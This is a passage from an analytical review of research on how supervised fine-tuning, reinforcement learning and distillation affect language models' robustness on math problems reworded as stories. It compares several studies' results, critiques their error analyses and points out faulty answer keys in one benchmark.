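That advantage may be large. Alibaba's 8B model scored 42.8% on AIME 2025 after its first stage, while Li and colleagues' checkpoint scored 28.6% on AIME 2025 and 2026 together. The tests differed in their token limits as well as their problems. Alibaba normally allows up to 38,912 tokens per AIME answer, and Li and colleagues allowed 16,384.

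*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the later stages more cleanly. Alibaba took one 8B checkpoint from the end of its first training stage and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and coding problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 17,920 |
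| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 1,800 |

Here both methods started from the same model, and on-policy distillation gained more than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute, not counting what was used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning still added 12 to 13 points on each AIME exam. Alibaba also reports that only distillation raised the share of AIME problems solved within 64 attempts, though the rise was one problem on each exam. All these scores are for the original wording, so they confirm that on-policy distillation is a powerful later stage but don't show whether it makes a model more robust.

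In ContextMATH, Cao and colleagues also tested both their own SFT models and Alibaba's released models from the same Qwen3 bases. On the AIME 2024 CS stories, the released 4B, 8B and 14B models had relative drops about 5, 13 and 14 points smaller than those of the SFT models. This suggests that the released models' advantage extends to stories, although the comparison has the same weakness as Li and colleagues' because Alibaba's first stage was different.

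The answers also became more uniform. For Qwen3-4B, the most common answer to a problem accounted for 37% of attempts after Li and colleagues' SFT and 70% in the released model. Reinforcement learning was still involved indirectly, because the teacher models that Alibaba used had been trained with it. On-policy distillation may be an efficient way to pass on what a larger model learned from RL.

### A reinforcement learning model from 2024

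The two scores in the DeepSeekMath comparison are nearly equal, at 20% and 21%, but they can't show how much consistency reinforcement learning itself added or removed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that DeepSeek trained the RL model from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had learned from 776,000 examples in English and Chinese. Li and colleagues did not test the Instruct model. Their SFT checkpoint was trained separately from the same base, partly on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a later and much stronger model. The comparison is therefore between an older recipe that ended in reinforcement learning and a newer one without it.

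DeepSeek's training also differed from the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models. It used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. It limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that AIME problems usually require. Li and colleagues say the reward came from a rule-based checker, but DeepSeek trained a separate model to score the answers.

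DeepSeek compared the RL model with the model it was trained from on standard problems. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often after reinforcement learning, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer did not rise. DeepSeek suggests this may be partly because all the reinforcement learning questions came from the earlier supervised stage.

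## Other comparisons of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Cao and colleagues' claim seems to contradict a better-known result. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks and then changed the tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on the changed tasks, while supervised training reduced it. If this were true in general, a supervised stage would tie a model to the format of its training problems and reinforcement learning would make it more robust to problems written as stories, which is nearly the opposite of what Cao and colleagues report.

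The findings conflict partly because researchers have used "generalise" to mean handling new rules, new subjects or new exams. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and none is the same as solving a familiar problem set in a new story.

### New rules for a familiar game

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images. In one task, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 under the training rule but 27 under the test rule, so the model needs a new solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. The prompt always includes the rule. In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such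 as "northeast" but must use relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

One copy of the model continued training with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. On the text version of GeneralPoints, accuracy under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with SFT. On the text version of V-IRL, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. The results were similar for changes in appearance. When the model trained on pictures of black cards, its accuracy on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

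Both copies had already been through a first round of SFT. Chu and colleagues needed it because the base model gave long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't score, and every attempt to start with reinforcement learning failed. Their experiment therefore compares further SFT with reinforcement learning as later stages. The further SFT did serious harm, which supports Cao and colleagues' view that it adds little, but the results contradict their view of later reinforcement learning.

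However, the gain from reinforcement learning depended on feedback from a checker, which the model could use to revise each answer. With up to ten checks, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GeneralPoints under the new rule by 6.0 points, but with a single check it added only 0.5. Models get no such feedback on ContextMATH, so the 0.5-point gain is the fairer comparison.

The failure of SFT also depended on how the training examples were written. If every prompt says that a king is worth 10, a model can do well in training without using the rule. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to General Points and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Varying the instructions during SFT removed this shortcut and allowed the models to follow new instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the solutions helped with harder versions, such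 as General Points with five cards or Sokoban on a larger grid. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems. They used SFT to train two copies on correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model, one on long reasoning and the other on shorter answers. They trained a third copy with reinforcement learning, using GRPO.

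On mathematics, the average score was 53.8% after reinforcement learning and 49.8% after SFT on long reasoning. The gap was much wider on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench2, where the reinforcement learning model scored 40.6% and the better of the two SFT models scored 23.5%. The base model had scored 29.7%, so SFT on mathematics had made the model worse at programming. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning led by only 1.8 points, or fewer than four questions. SFT led by 3.9 points on a planning test. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% after SFT on long reasoning.

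Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT damages other skills because it changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. When they asked the models for a resignation email, 158 tokens in the SFT model's response had a different rank in the base model's predictions, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are little use in an email. But Hu and colleagues found that banning such words lowers accuracy on AIME, so using them can hurt on one kind of task and help on another.

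The SFT runs were also short, at one and a half passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model for one pass on about 20,000 mathematics problems, with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. They got a similar result, with large gains in mathematics but small gains or losses elsewhere. When they trained for eight passes, scores on several of the tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Responses grew much longer as scores fell and shorter again as scores recovered.

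The first two columns of results below come from Huan and colleagues, and the third from Ren and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy before and after training, either on long reasoning or by reinforcement learning.

| Test | SFT, 1.5 passes (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | SFT, 8 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 52.0 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 → 85.0 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
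| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 55.9 | 42.6 → 57.7 | 44.1 → 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench2 (programming) | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 40.6 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 42.3 | 69.2 → 70.0 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 → 2.3 | 35.7 → 40.7 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

The two groups got quite different scores for the same base model, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable. The direction of the changes is clearer, since after eight passes SFT improved every score in the table, including the three that had fallen in Huan and colleagues' run.

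The 2.3% score on HaluEval is probably a formatting problem. The task is to judge whether content is factual or made up, so guessing should be right about half the time. A model can score 2.3% only if most of its answers are in a form the checker doesn't accept. Ren and colleagues saw no such collapse even in a one-pass run, which scored 75.2%.

Extra passes over the training data did not make up for poor solutions. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with short, human-written ones of mixed quality, the 14B model's score on LiveCodeBench2 fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and its MATH-500 score also fell slightly. But training on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. The model had apparently learned search and checking methods that it could use outside the game. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters,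 gained little or got worse on every test when it trained on the long mathematics solutions.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on other tasks were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

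### How many solutions each method sees

Even when both methods use the same problems, they train on different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses a single solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on twelve other tasks.

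Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse elsewhere. With 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT did almost as well overall. When Hou and colleagues added 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning, SFT did equally well. They suggest that the incorrect attempts still contained useful steps.

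The best SFT run outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of the solutions it trained on came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and the other 10% came from Qwen3-14B. This result is good evidence that a model can learn to generalise by imitation, but not that developers can do without reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues think larger sets of solutions help because they include more of the rare methods. They support this with a proof about a simplified one-layer model, in which each question has $K$ valid methods and the training solutions use one far more often than the rest. Reinforcement learning gives all $K$ methods nearly equal probability because every correct answer earns the same reward, while SFT learns mainly the common ones. On test questions that only one method can solve, SFT does well if that method accounts for at least $1/\log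 K$ of the training solutions, but succeeds at most half the time if its share is $1/K$ or less.

The proof assumes a starting model that is equally likely to use each method. Real base models use some methods more than others, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a method that the model never uses. Its advantage is therefore likely to be smaller in practice than in the proof.

### The next year's exam

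The strongest outside support for Cao and colleagues comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). They suspected that many reported gains came from differences in testing, because changing only the random seed could move a model's AIME 2024 score by several points, and changing the computer could move it by up to 8 points. They retested released models with the same software, averaged ten runs on each AIME exam and chose the best sampling settings for each model.

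The table gives the changes they measured, in percentage points, from the starting model to the later one.

| Starting model → later model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → STILL-3 | RL | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → DeepScaleR | RL | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → Light-R1 | RL | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Oat-Zero | RL | +7.3 | +0.1 |
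| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → LIMR | RL | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → s1.1-7B | SFT | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → OpenThinker | SFT | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → OpenThinker2 | SFT | +40.7 | +33.7 |

Several of the gains from reinforcement learning nearly disappeared on the newer exam, while the gains from SFT remained large. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting and that SFT on long reasoning generalises better. DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero are exceptions, since they improved almost equally on both exams.

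Comparing models' gains over their base models is safer than comparing their scores, because AIME 2025 was harder for most models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the older problems and 8.7% on AIME 2025 before any reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because its training data included the older problems. LIMR, which was trained from that model, fell from 30.7% to 7.8%, but because its base model also fell, this drop alone does not show that reinforcement learning had a severe effect.

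The supervised models in the table all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned. Hochlehnert and colleagues' results therefore support Cao and colleagues' doubts about later reinforcement learning but contradict their claim that further SFT adds little. As with s1.1-32B in ContextMATH, a later supervised stage helped a great deal when it introduced long reasoning. The comparison gives SFT an advantage, because the supervised models learned from much stronger teachers, while reinforcement learning was limited to what the small models could already produce.

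### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what changed between training and testing, the starting model for reinforcement learning, and the kind of solutions used for SFT.

| Study | What changed in the test | RL started from | Solutions for SFT | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Rules or appearance | SFT model | No long reasoning | RL |
| Huan and colleagues | Subject | Base model | Long or short, 1.5 passes | RL |
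| Ren and colleagues | Subject | Base model | Long, 8 passes | SFT on reasoning tasks |
| Hou and colleagues | Subject | Base model | Many per problem | About equal, or SFT |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Exam year | Distilled or base models | Long | SFT |
| Cao and colleagues | Wording | Mostly distilled models | Long | SFT, by relative drop on AIME |

GeneralPoints keeps the wording familiar but changes one rule, so the model has to detect that an old solution no longer works. In ContextMATH's story problems, an old method still works because only the wording has changed, and the model has to identify that method. SFT on examples that never vary could easily make a model worse at GeneralPoints without making it worse at ContextMATH.

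The difference in starting models explains more of the conflict between Cao and colleagues and Huan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from a base model can teach long reasoning and the right answer format, but a distilled model has already learned both. Huan and colleagues' result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can be a good first stage, not that it would add much after distillation. In GeneralPoints, by contrast, the first stage mainly gave the model a stable answer format, so reinforcement learning still had most of the reasoning to improve.

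Differences in starting models also make it harder to interpret Huan and colleagues' survey of released models, which they cite as further evidence that reinforcement learning transfers better. The reinforcement learning models in their detailed results all started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions, which had more general skill to lose. One of the seven, s1.1-32B, got worse on tasks that need little reasoning, even though it became more robust on ContextMATH. Forgetting how to chat or follow instructions is a real drawback, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can solve a story problem.

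### What other groups have reproduced

Huan and colleagues, using Qwen3-14B, and Hou and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-7B, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting from a base model, improves performance on other subjects. Some of this improvement may again be due to format. In Hou and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 9.2% to 45.7%. The model is unlikely to have learned enough about subjects such as law or biology from mathematics problems to explain a gain that large.

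Two groups reproduced the poor transfer of brief SFT, but both also removed it, so it is hard to defend as a general rule. Ren and colleagues removed it by training for more passes, and Hou and colleagues did so by training on more solutions. Ren and colleagues also saw late gains in models from InternLM, IBM and Google, so the recovery isn't limited to Qwen. But no independent group has yet repeated their eight-pass experiment with the same data.

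Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, still starts from the view that reinforcement learning generalizes better, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering SFT data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to training conditions and suggests that they may account for many of SFT's failures.

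ContextMATH independently supports some of Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurements. On the original problems, Cao and colleagues also found that DeepScaleR's gain mostly carried over to the next year's exam, while STILL-3's gain shrank by about half.

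## Failure to extract the mathematics from the story

To answer a story problem, a model must first work out which mathematical problem the story contains, a step called formulation, and then solve that problem. Cao and colleagues argue that models fail mainly at formulation. This could explain why later training helps less with story problems, since reinforcement learning on problems in standard notation gives a model no practice in formulation. This explanation also needs evidence that later training does not improve formulation, but Cao and colleagues' evidence is only about where models fail.

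### Sorting the wrong answers

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the AIME stories. They included a story only if the same model had solved the original problem, so the mathematics itself was unlikely to be too hard for the model. GPT-5 labelled each error as formulation, calculation, logic or "other", which covered faults such as unfinished or repetitive answers. About 80% of each model's failures were formulation errors.

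One of their examples is a story about a gear. The time for one rotation is adjustable, "but it must not exceed six rotations per minute". DeepSeek-R1 failed to recognise the intended condition, that a rotation takes at least 10 seconds. But the sentence is badly written, because "it" refers to a time and the limit is a speed. A reader who applies the limit to the time gets the opposite condition, that a rotation takes at most 10 seconds. Their other example is the story of the two rectangular platforms, where R1's reading was at least as natural as the intended one. GPT-5 labelled this an incorrect interpretation too, with a secondary logic error at the end.

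GPT-5 had no category for a faulty story, so if a model reads an ambiguous sentence in an unintended way, the error probably counts as the model's. Two examples can't show how often this happened, but Cao and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem. They report no human check of GPT-5's labels. The 80% figure is safest treated as an estimate of how often the model's reading differed from the intended one, whether the model or the story was at fault.

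Other studies report a much smaller share of formulation errors than Cao and colleagues do. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Calculation errors were the most common type for every model, although the experts used that label only when no more basic error, such as a wrong set-up, applied. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 185 errors in understanding the problem, 230 in logic and 135 in arithmetic or algebra. Cao and colleagues' share is probably higher partly because their selection of stories leaves out most of the cases where the mathematics itself was too hard.

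### Testing formulation separately

Cao and colleagues also gave 11 models the stories and asked them to write out the underlying mathematical problem without solving it. The model o1-mini judged whether each result was equivalent to the original problem. Cao and colleagues checked its judgments on two of the Qwen3 models by hand and agreed with more than 90% of them.

Let $F$ mean that the model's formulation is correct, and $R$ that its answer is correct when it solves the story. Cao and colleagues report three measures:

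- Formulation accuracy, $P(F)$, is the share of formulations that are correct.
- Necessity, $P(F \mid R)$, is the share of correct answers for which the formulation was also correct.
- Sufficiency, $P(R \mid F)$, is the share of correct formulations for which the answer was also correct.

The probability that both the formulation and the answer are correct can be written in two ways:

$$P(F)\,P(R \mid F) = P(R)\,P(F \mid R).$$

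Dividing by the necessity gives the accuracy on stories:

$$P(R) = \frac{P(F)\,P(R \mid F)}{P(F \mid R)}.$$

For Qwen3-8B, this is 0.738 × 0.607 / 0.838 = 53.5%. Its measured accuracy, averaged over the five sets of stories, is 53.9%. A small difference is expected because the formula holds for a single set of attempts, and the inputs here are rounded averages over five sets.

The formula gives an estimate of how much a model would gain from perfect formulation or perfect solving. If Qwen3-8B formulated every story correctly and its sufficiency stayed the same, its accuracy would equal its sufficiency, about 61%. If it instead solved every problem that it now formulates correctly, its accuracy would be about 82%, which is the 73.8% of problems it formulates correctly plus the 8.7% it already solves despite an incorrect formulation.

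The table gives the same estimates for other models. The sufficiency column is also the estimated accuracy with perfect formulation.

| Model | Formulation accuracy (%) | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Story accuracy from the formula (%) | Story accuracy with perfect solving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1 | 58.5 | 23.5 | 19 | 56 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 35 | 68 |
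| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.0 | 79.3 | 53.3 | 47 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 83.8 | 60.7 | 53 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.0 | 81.9 | 64.9 | 59 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 79 | 93 |

Every model in the table would gain much more from perfect solving than from perfect formulation. GPT-5 would gain about 14 points from perfect solving and 4 from perfect formulation. These estimates are calculated only from averages and depend on some doubtful assumptions, so they don't disprove the view that formulation is the main weakness, though they seem to contradict it.

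The averages weight each set of stories equally, although the MATH-500 set has 262 problems, according to Cao and colleagues' slides, and each AIME set has 30. Counting every problem equally would raise Qwen3-8B's story accuracy from 54% to 70%, because most of the problems are in the easier MATH-500 set.

### What the formulation test misses

The 61% accuracy estimated for perfect formulation is probably too low. Qwen3-8B solves 73.6% of the original problems when the problem sets are weighted as they are for the stories, and a model that turned every story back into its original problem should do about as well. Perfect formulation would then add about 20 points instead of 7, although perfect solving would still add more.

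The estimate is low because the formulations came from a separate prompt. A model may write out the problem correctly when that is its only task, but misread a condition while solving the story. The test counts this as a solving failure because the separate formulation was correct.

The opposite also happens. GPT-5 attempted each AIME story once, so its percentages convert to counts. The counts for the 120 AIME stories, SG and CS together, are as follows.

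| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulation | 78 | 17 |
| Incorrect formulation | 15 | 10 |

GPT-5 solved 15 of the 25 stories that it had apparently formulated incorrectly. AIME answers are hard to guess, so it probably understood most of these 15 when it solved them. It both formulated and solved 78 stories correctly, but about 74 would be expected even if its formulations and answers were unrelated within each set of stories. The test is therefore a weak predictor of which AIME stories GPT-5 will solve.

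Cao and colleagues call correct formulation a prerequisite for success, partly because necessity, $P(F \mid R)$, is on average higher than formulation accuracy, $P(F)$, for every model. But this happens whenever correct formulations and correct answers tend to occur together, even if one does not cause the other. The connection is stronger for Qwen3-8B than for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B solved about 61% of the stories it formulated correctly and 33% of those it did not.

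Judging errors could explain some of the cases where a model solved the story but its formulation was marked incorrect. The judge, o1-mini, compared each formulation with the original problem, so it could mark a formulation wrong even if it accurately described a flawed story. In the drone story, for example, a model that took "below" literally would write a slightly different problem from the original.

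GPT-5's results on MATH-500 also suggest that the test has faults. Its scores on the three measures imply that it solved about 83% of those stories, almost the same as Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open model with 14 billion parameters (83.1%), and Qwen3-32B (82.7%). Since models of such different ability scored about the same, some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous stories or the way answers are checked.

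### Harder problems, harder stories

Problem difficulty affects both formulation and solving. On the SG stories, Qwen3-4B's formulation accuracy was 84.8% for MATH-500, 74.2% for AIME 2024 and 51.7% for AIME 2025. GPT-5's accuracy was 90.5%, 93.3% and 80.0%, dropping only for AIME 2025.

If the stories that a model misreads also contain its hardest problems, it would solve fewer of them than average even after a correct formulation. The estimated gain from perfect formulation would then be too high, whereas the separate prompt makes it too low. The two effects may partly cancel out, but the averages alone are not enough to determine by how much.

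The link with difficulty is also consistent with some relative drops growing after reinforcement learning. The model can then solve harder problems than before, and the stories for those problems are probably harder to turn into mathematics.

### Two ways of counting failures

The 80% figure and the estimates from the formula are compatible because they count different failures. Qwen3-32B, which is in both analyses, solved on average about 76% of the original AIME problems and 56% of the stories, so it would fail about 44 out of 100 attempts at stories. It would fail about 24 of these even in the original wording, which leaves about 20 failures caused by the story.

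GPT-5 sorted roughly those 20 failures. If 80% of them are formulation errors, that makes 16, or just over a third of all 44 failures. The separate formulation test gives a similar result, with Qwen3-32B getting both the formulation and the answer wrong in about 16% of its attempts at the AIME stories. The match is partly luck, since some of those attempts were at problems the model can't solve in any wording, but it shows that both analyses can be right.

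Poor formulation can therefore account for most of the accuracy a model loses when a problem is told as a story, even though most wrong answers have other causes. Robustness measures this loss, so the 80% figure supports Cao and colleagues' explanation better than the formula alone would suggest. A developer who only wants a model to solve more story problems might still gain more by improving its mathematics.

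### Formulation on easier problems

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite weakness on much easier problems. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of simple word problems. In one problem, a person earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To test formulation, they asked the model to write the expression 12 × (50/60), or x × (y/60) when letters replaced the numbers. To test computation, they gave the model the expression and asked for its value.

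When the models had to answer without writing out steps, they were better at finding the expression than at calculating its value. Writing out steps raised their accuracy in computation by an average of 58.7 points across four models, but their accuracy in formulation with letters by only 6.7. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model may understand a problem correctly and still give a wrong final answer, and that arithmetic errors may explain some of the losses on reworded problems.

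The researchers also looked for the two steps inside the models. In Llama 3 8B, signs of the required operation, such as addition, appeared in the middle layers, and the calculation followed a few layers later. When they replaced the model's internal representation of x + y with one of x − y, its answer to a problem with 5 and 3 changed from 8 to 2. The model apparently represented the operation in a form it could apply to different numbers.

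These results conflict less with Cao and colleagues' than they first seem to. Language models find it hard to calculate without writing out the steps, and the reasoning models in ContextMATH always write them out. Once calculation is no longer the obstacle, formulation can become the main one, especially in a long story where some conditions are hidden. Even on the simple problems, with letters in place of numbers, Llama 3 8B found the right expression 45.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 76.8%.

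Cheng and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that training a model to reason at length in a first supervised stage might improve its accuracy on story problems without making it much better at formulation. This could happen if writing out steps mainly helps with computation. But their models wrote at most 512 tokens about simple problems, while DeepSeek's distilled models write thousands of tokens and have room to reconsider how they read the story.

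### Formulation before and after reinforcement learning

No published study seems to measure how well a model formulates stories as mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues' formulation test included four of DeepSeek's distilled models, six Qwen3 models and GPT-5, but none of the models that other groups trained from them by reinforcement learning. One of the distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a formulation accuracy of 57.1%. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B from it, so giving that model the same test would show whether the training changed formulation accuracy.

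The closest evidence comes from *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Each model answered every MATH-500 problem 64 times before GRPO and 64 times after. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each answer contained all the essential steps of a reference solution, which the paper calls planning, and whether the model carried out those steps correctly, which it calls execution.

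Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, planned most problems correctly, while execution depended much more on model size. GRPO improved execution in all three models and had a smaller effect on planning. This is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning mainly trains solving, but planning had less room to improve, and choosing the right steps for a clearly stated problem differs from finding that problem in a story.

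Other studies of reinforcement learning classify errors in ways that don't isolate formulation:

- Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, include misreadings in one of their error categories, but report only whether a solution contains any error at all. GPT-4o, which sorted the errors, was right on only 57.8% of the examples that people had labelled.
- *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced reasoning errors on MATH-500 from 26.6% of answers to about 20–22%. It separates these errors only from faulty answer formats, so a misread problem would presumably count as a reasoning error.
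- *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that also learns from the ranking of attempts within a group. The new version made fewer errors near the start of its solutions, which the paper interprets as better formulation. It doesn't give the same analysis for the model before reinforcement learning, and an early error is not always a misreading.

Reinforcement learning can also train formulation directly. *Mathesis* (2025) describes using GRPO to train a model to translate problem statements into Lean, a formal language that computers can check. The model gets feedback on whether its translation is valid code and whether it preserves the problem's meaning. If the later stages in ContextMATH don't train formulation, the cause may be their choice of problems and rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. Supervised training isn't guaranteed to improve formulation, since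 Cao and colleagues tried to train a separate formulation model and failed.

However, a lack of practice in formulation would not by itself explain all the results. It should leave the relative drop unchanged, but AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B's relative drop grew on both sets of AIME SG stories. Unless this is chance, either the newly solved problems have harder stories, or the training made the model worse at reading stories.

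## Over-specialisation to standard formats, and contaminated tests

Cao and colleagues suggest that some later training leads to larger drops because it "can over-specialize to canonical formats". On this view, a model that keeps practising on problems in standard notation learns to match familiar wording with familiar solutions. This matching raises its score on competition problems but doesn't help, or even misleads it, when the same mathematics appears in a story about drones.

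This is Cao and colleagues' interpretation of their scores, and they did not test it directly. If it is right, later training should raise accuracy on the original problems while accuracy on reworded ones stalls or falls. A model should also tend to solve the familiar problem when given one that looks similar but differs in an important detail. ContextMATH only partly supports the first prediction, because later reinforcement learning on mathematics usually raised accuracy on the stories too, though by less than on the originals. Neither ContextMATH nor Golikov and colleagues' scrambled texts test the second prediction, because the stories are meant to keep the original problem and answer, and the scrambled texts leave the underlying problem unchanged.

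### Problems with an altered condition

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition problems so that the usual solution no longer works. GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual conditions for each of 220 problems from AIME 2022–2024 and the hardest level of MATH-500. Another model, o4-mini, filtered out variants that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person checked the rest, leaving 34 variants from AIME and 50 from MATH-500. Jang and colleagues also wrote 80 altered puzzles. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence.

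Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems but only 30% of the altered ones, and 86% of the original MATH-500 problems but only 31% of the altered ones. To check whether the model was reverting to the original problem, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of its reasoning with solutions to both versions. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

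This fits the second prediction, but it doesn't show which training stage is responsible. The table gives accuracy on the altered problems for some of the pairs Jang and colleagues compared.

| Pair | Altered AIME (%) | Altered MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, long reasoning off → on | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, long reasoning off → on | 42.6 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6 → 39.7 | 47.0 → 38.0 |
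| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 45.8 → 42.5 | 40.9 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 45.8 → 48.9 | 40.9 → 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct → DeepScaleR-1.5B | 24.6 → 33.8 | 20.3 → 33.4 |

The two largest losses come from comparing a single model with its long reasoning switched off and then on. The training is the same in both cases, so these losses show the effect of long reasoning, not of an extra training stage. In the other pairs, most losses are within or close to the reported uncertainty of 5 to 8 points, and DeepScaleR clearly gained. But DeepScaleR was trained from DeepSeek's distilled model, which Jang and colleagues did not test, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

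Jang and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion partly because they use a different measure. They count only attempts in which the model seems to have understood the altered conditions, which GPT-4o-mini judges from the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt. By this measure, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the altered AIME problems (53.3% against 59.1%), although it solved slightly more of them overall.

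Some of the expected answers are also wrong. Of the six altered mathematics problems printed as samples, three have faulty answers:

- One asks for the real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and expects x = 3 or x = −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so only x = 3 is correct.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The expected answer is 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 1/84.
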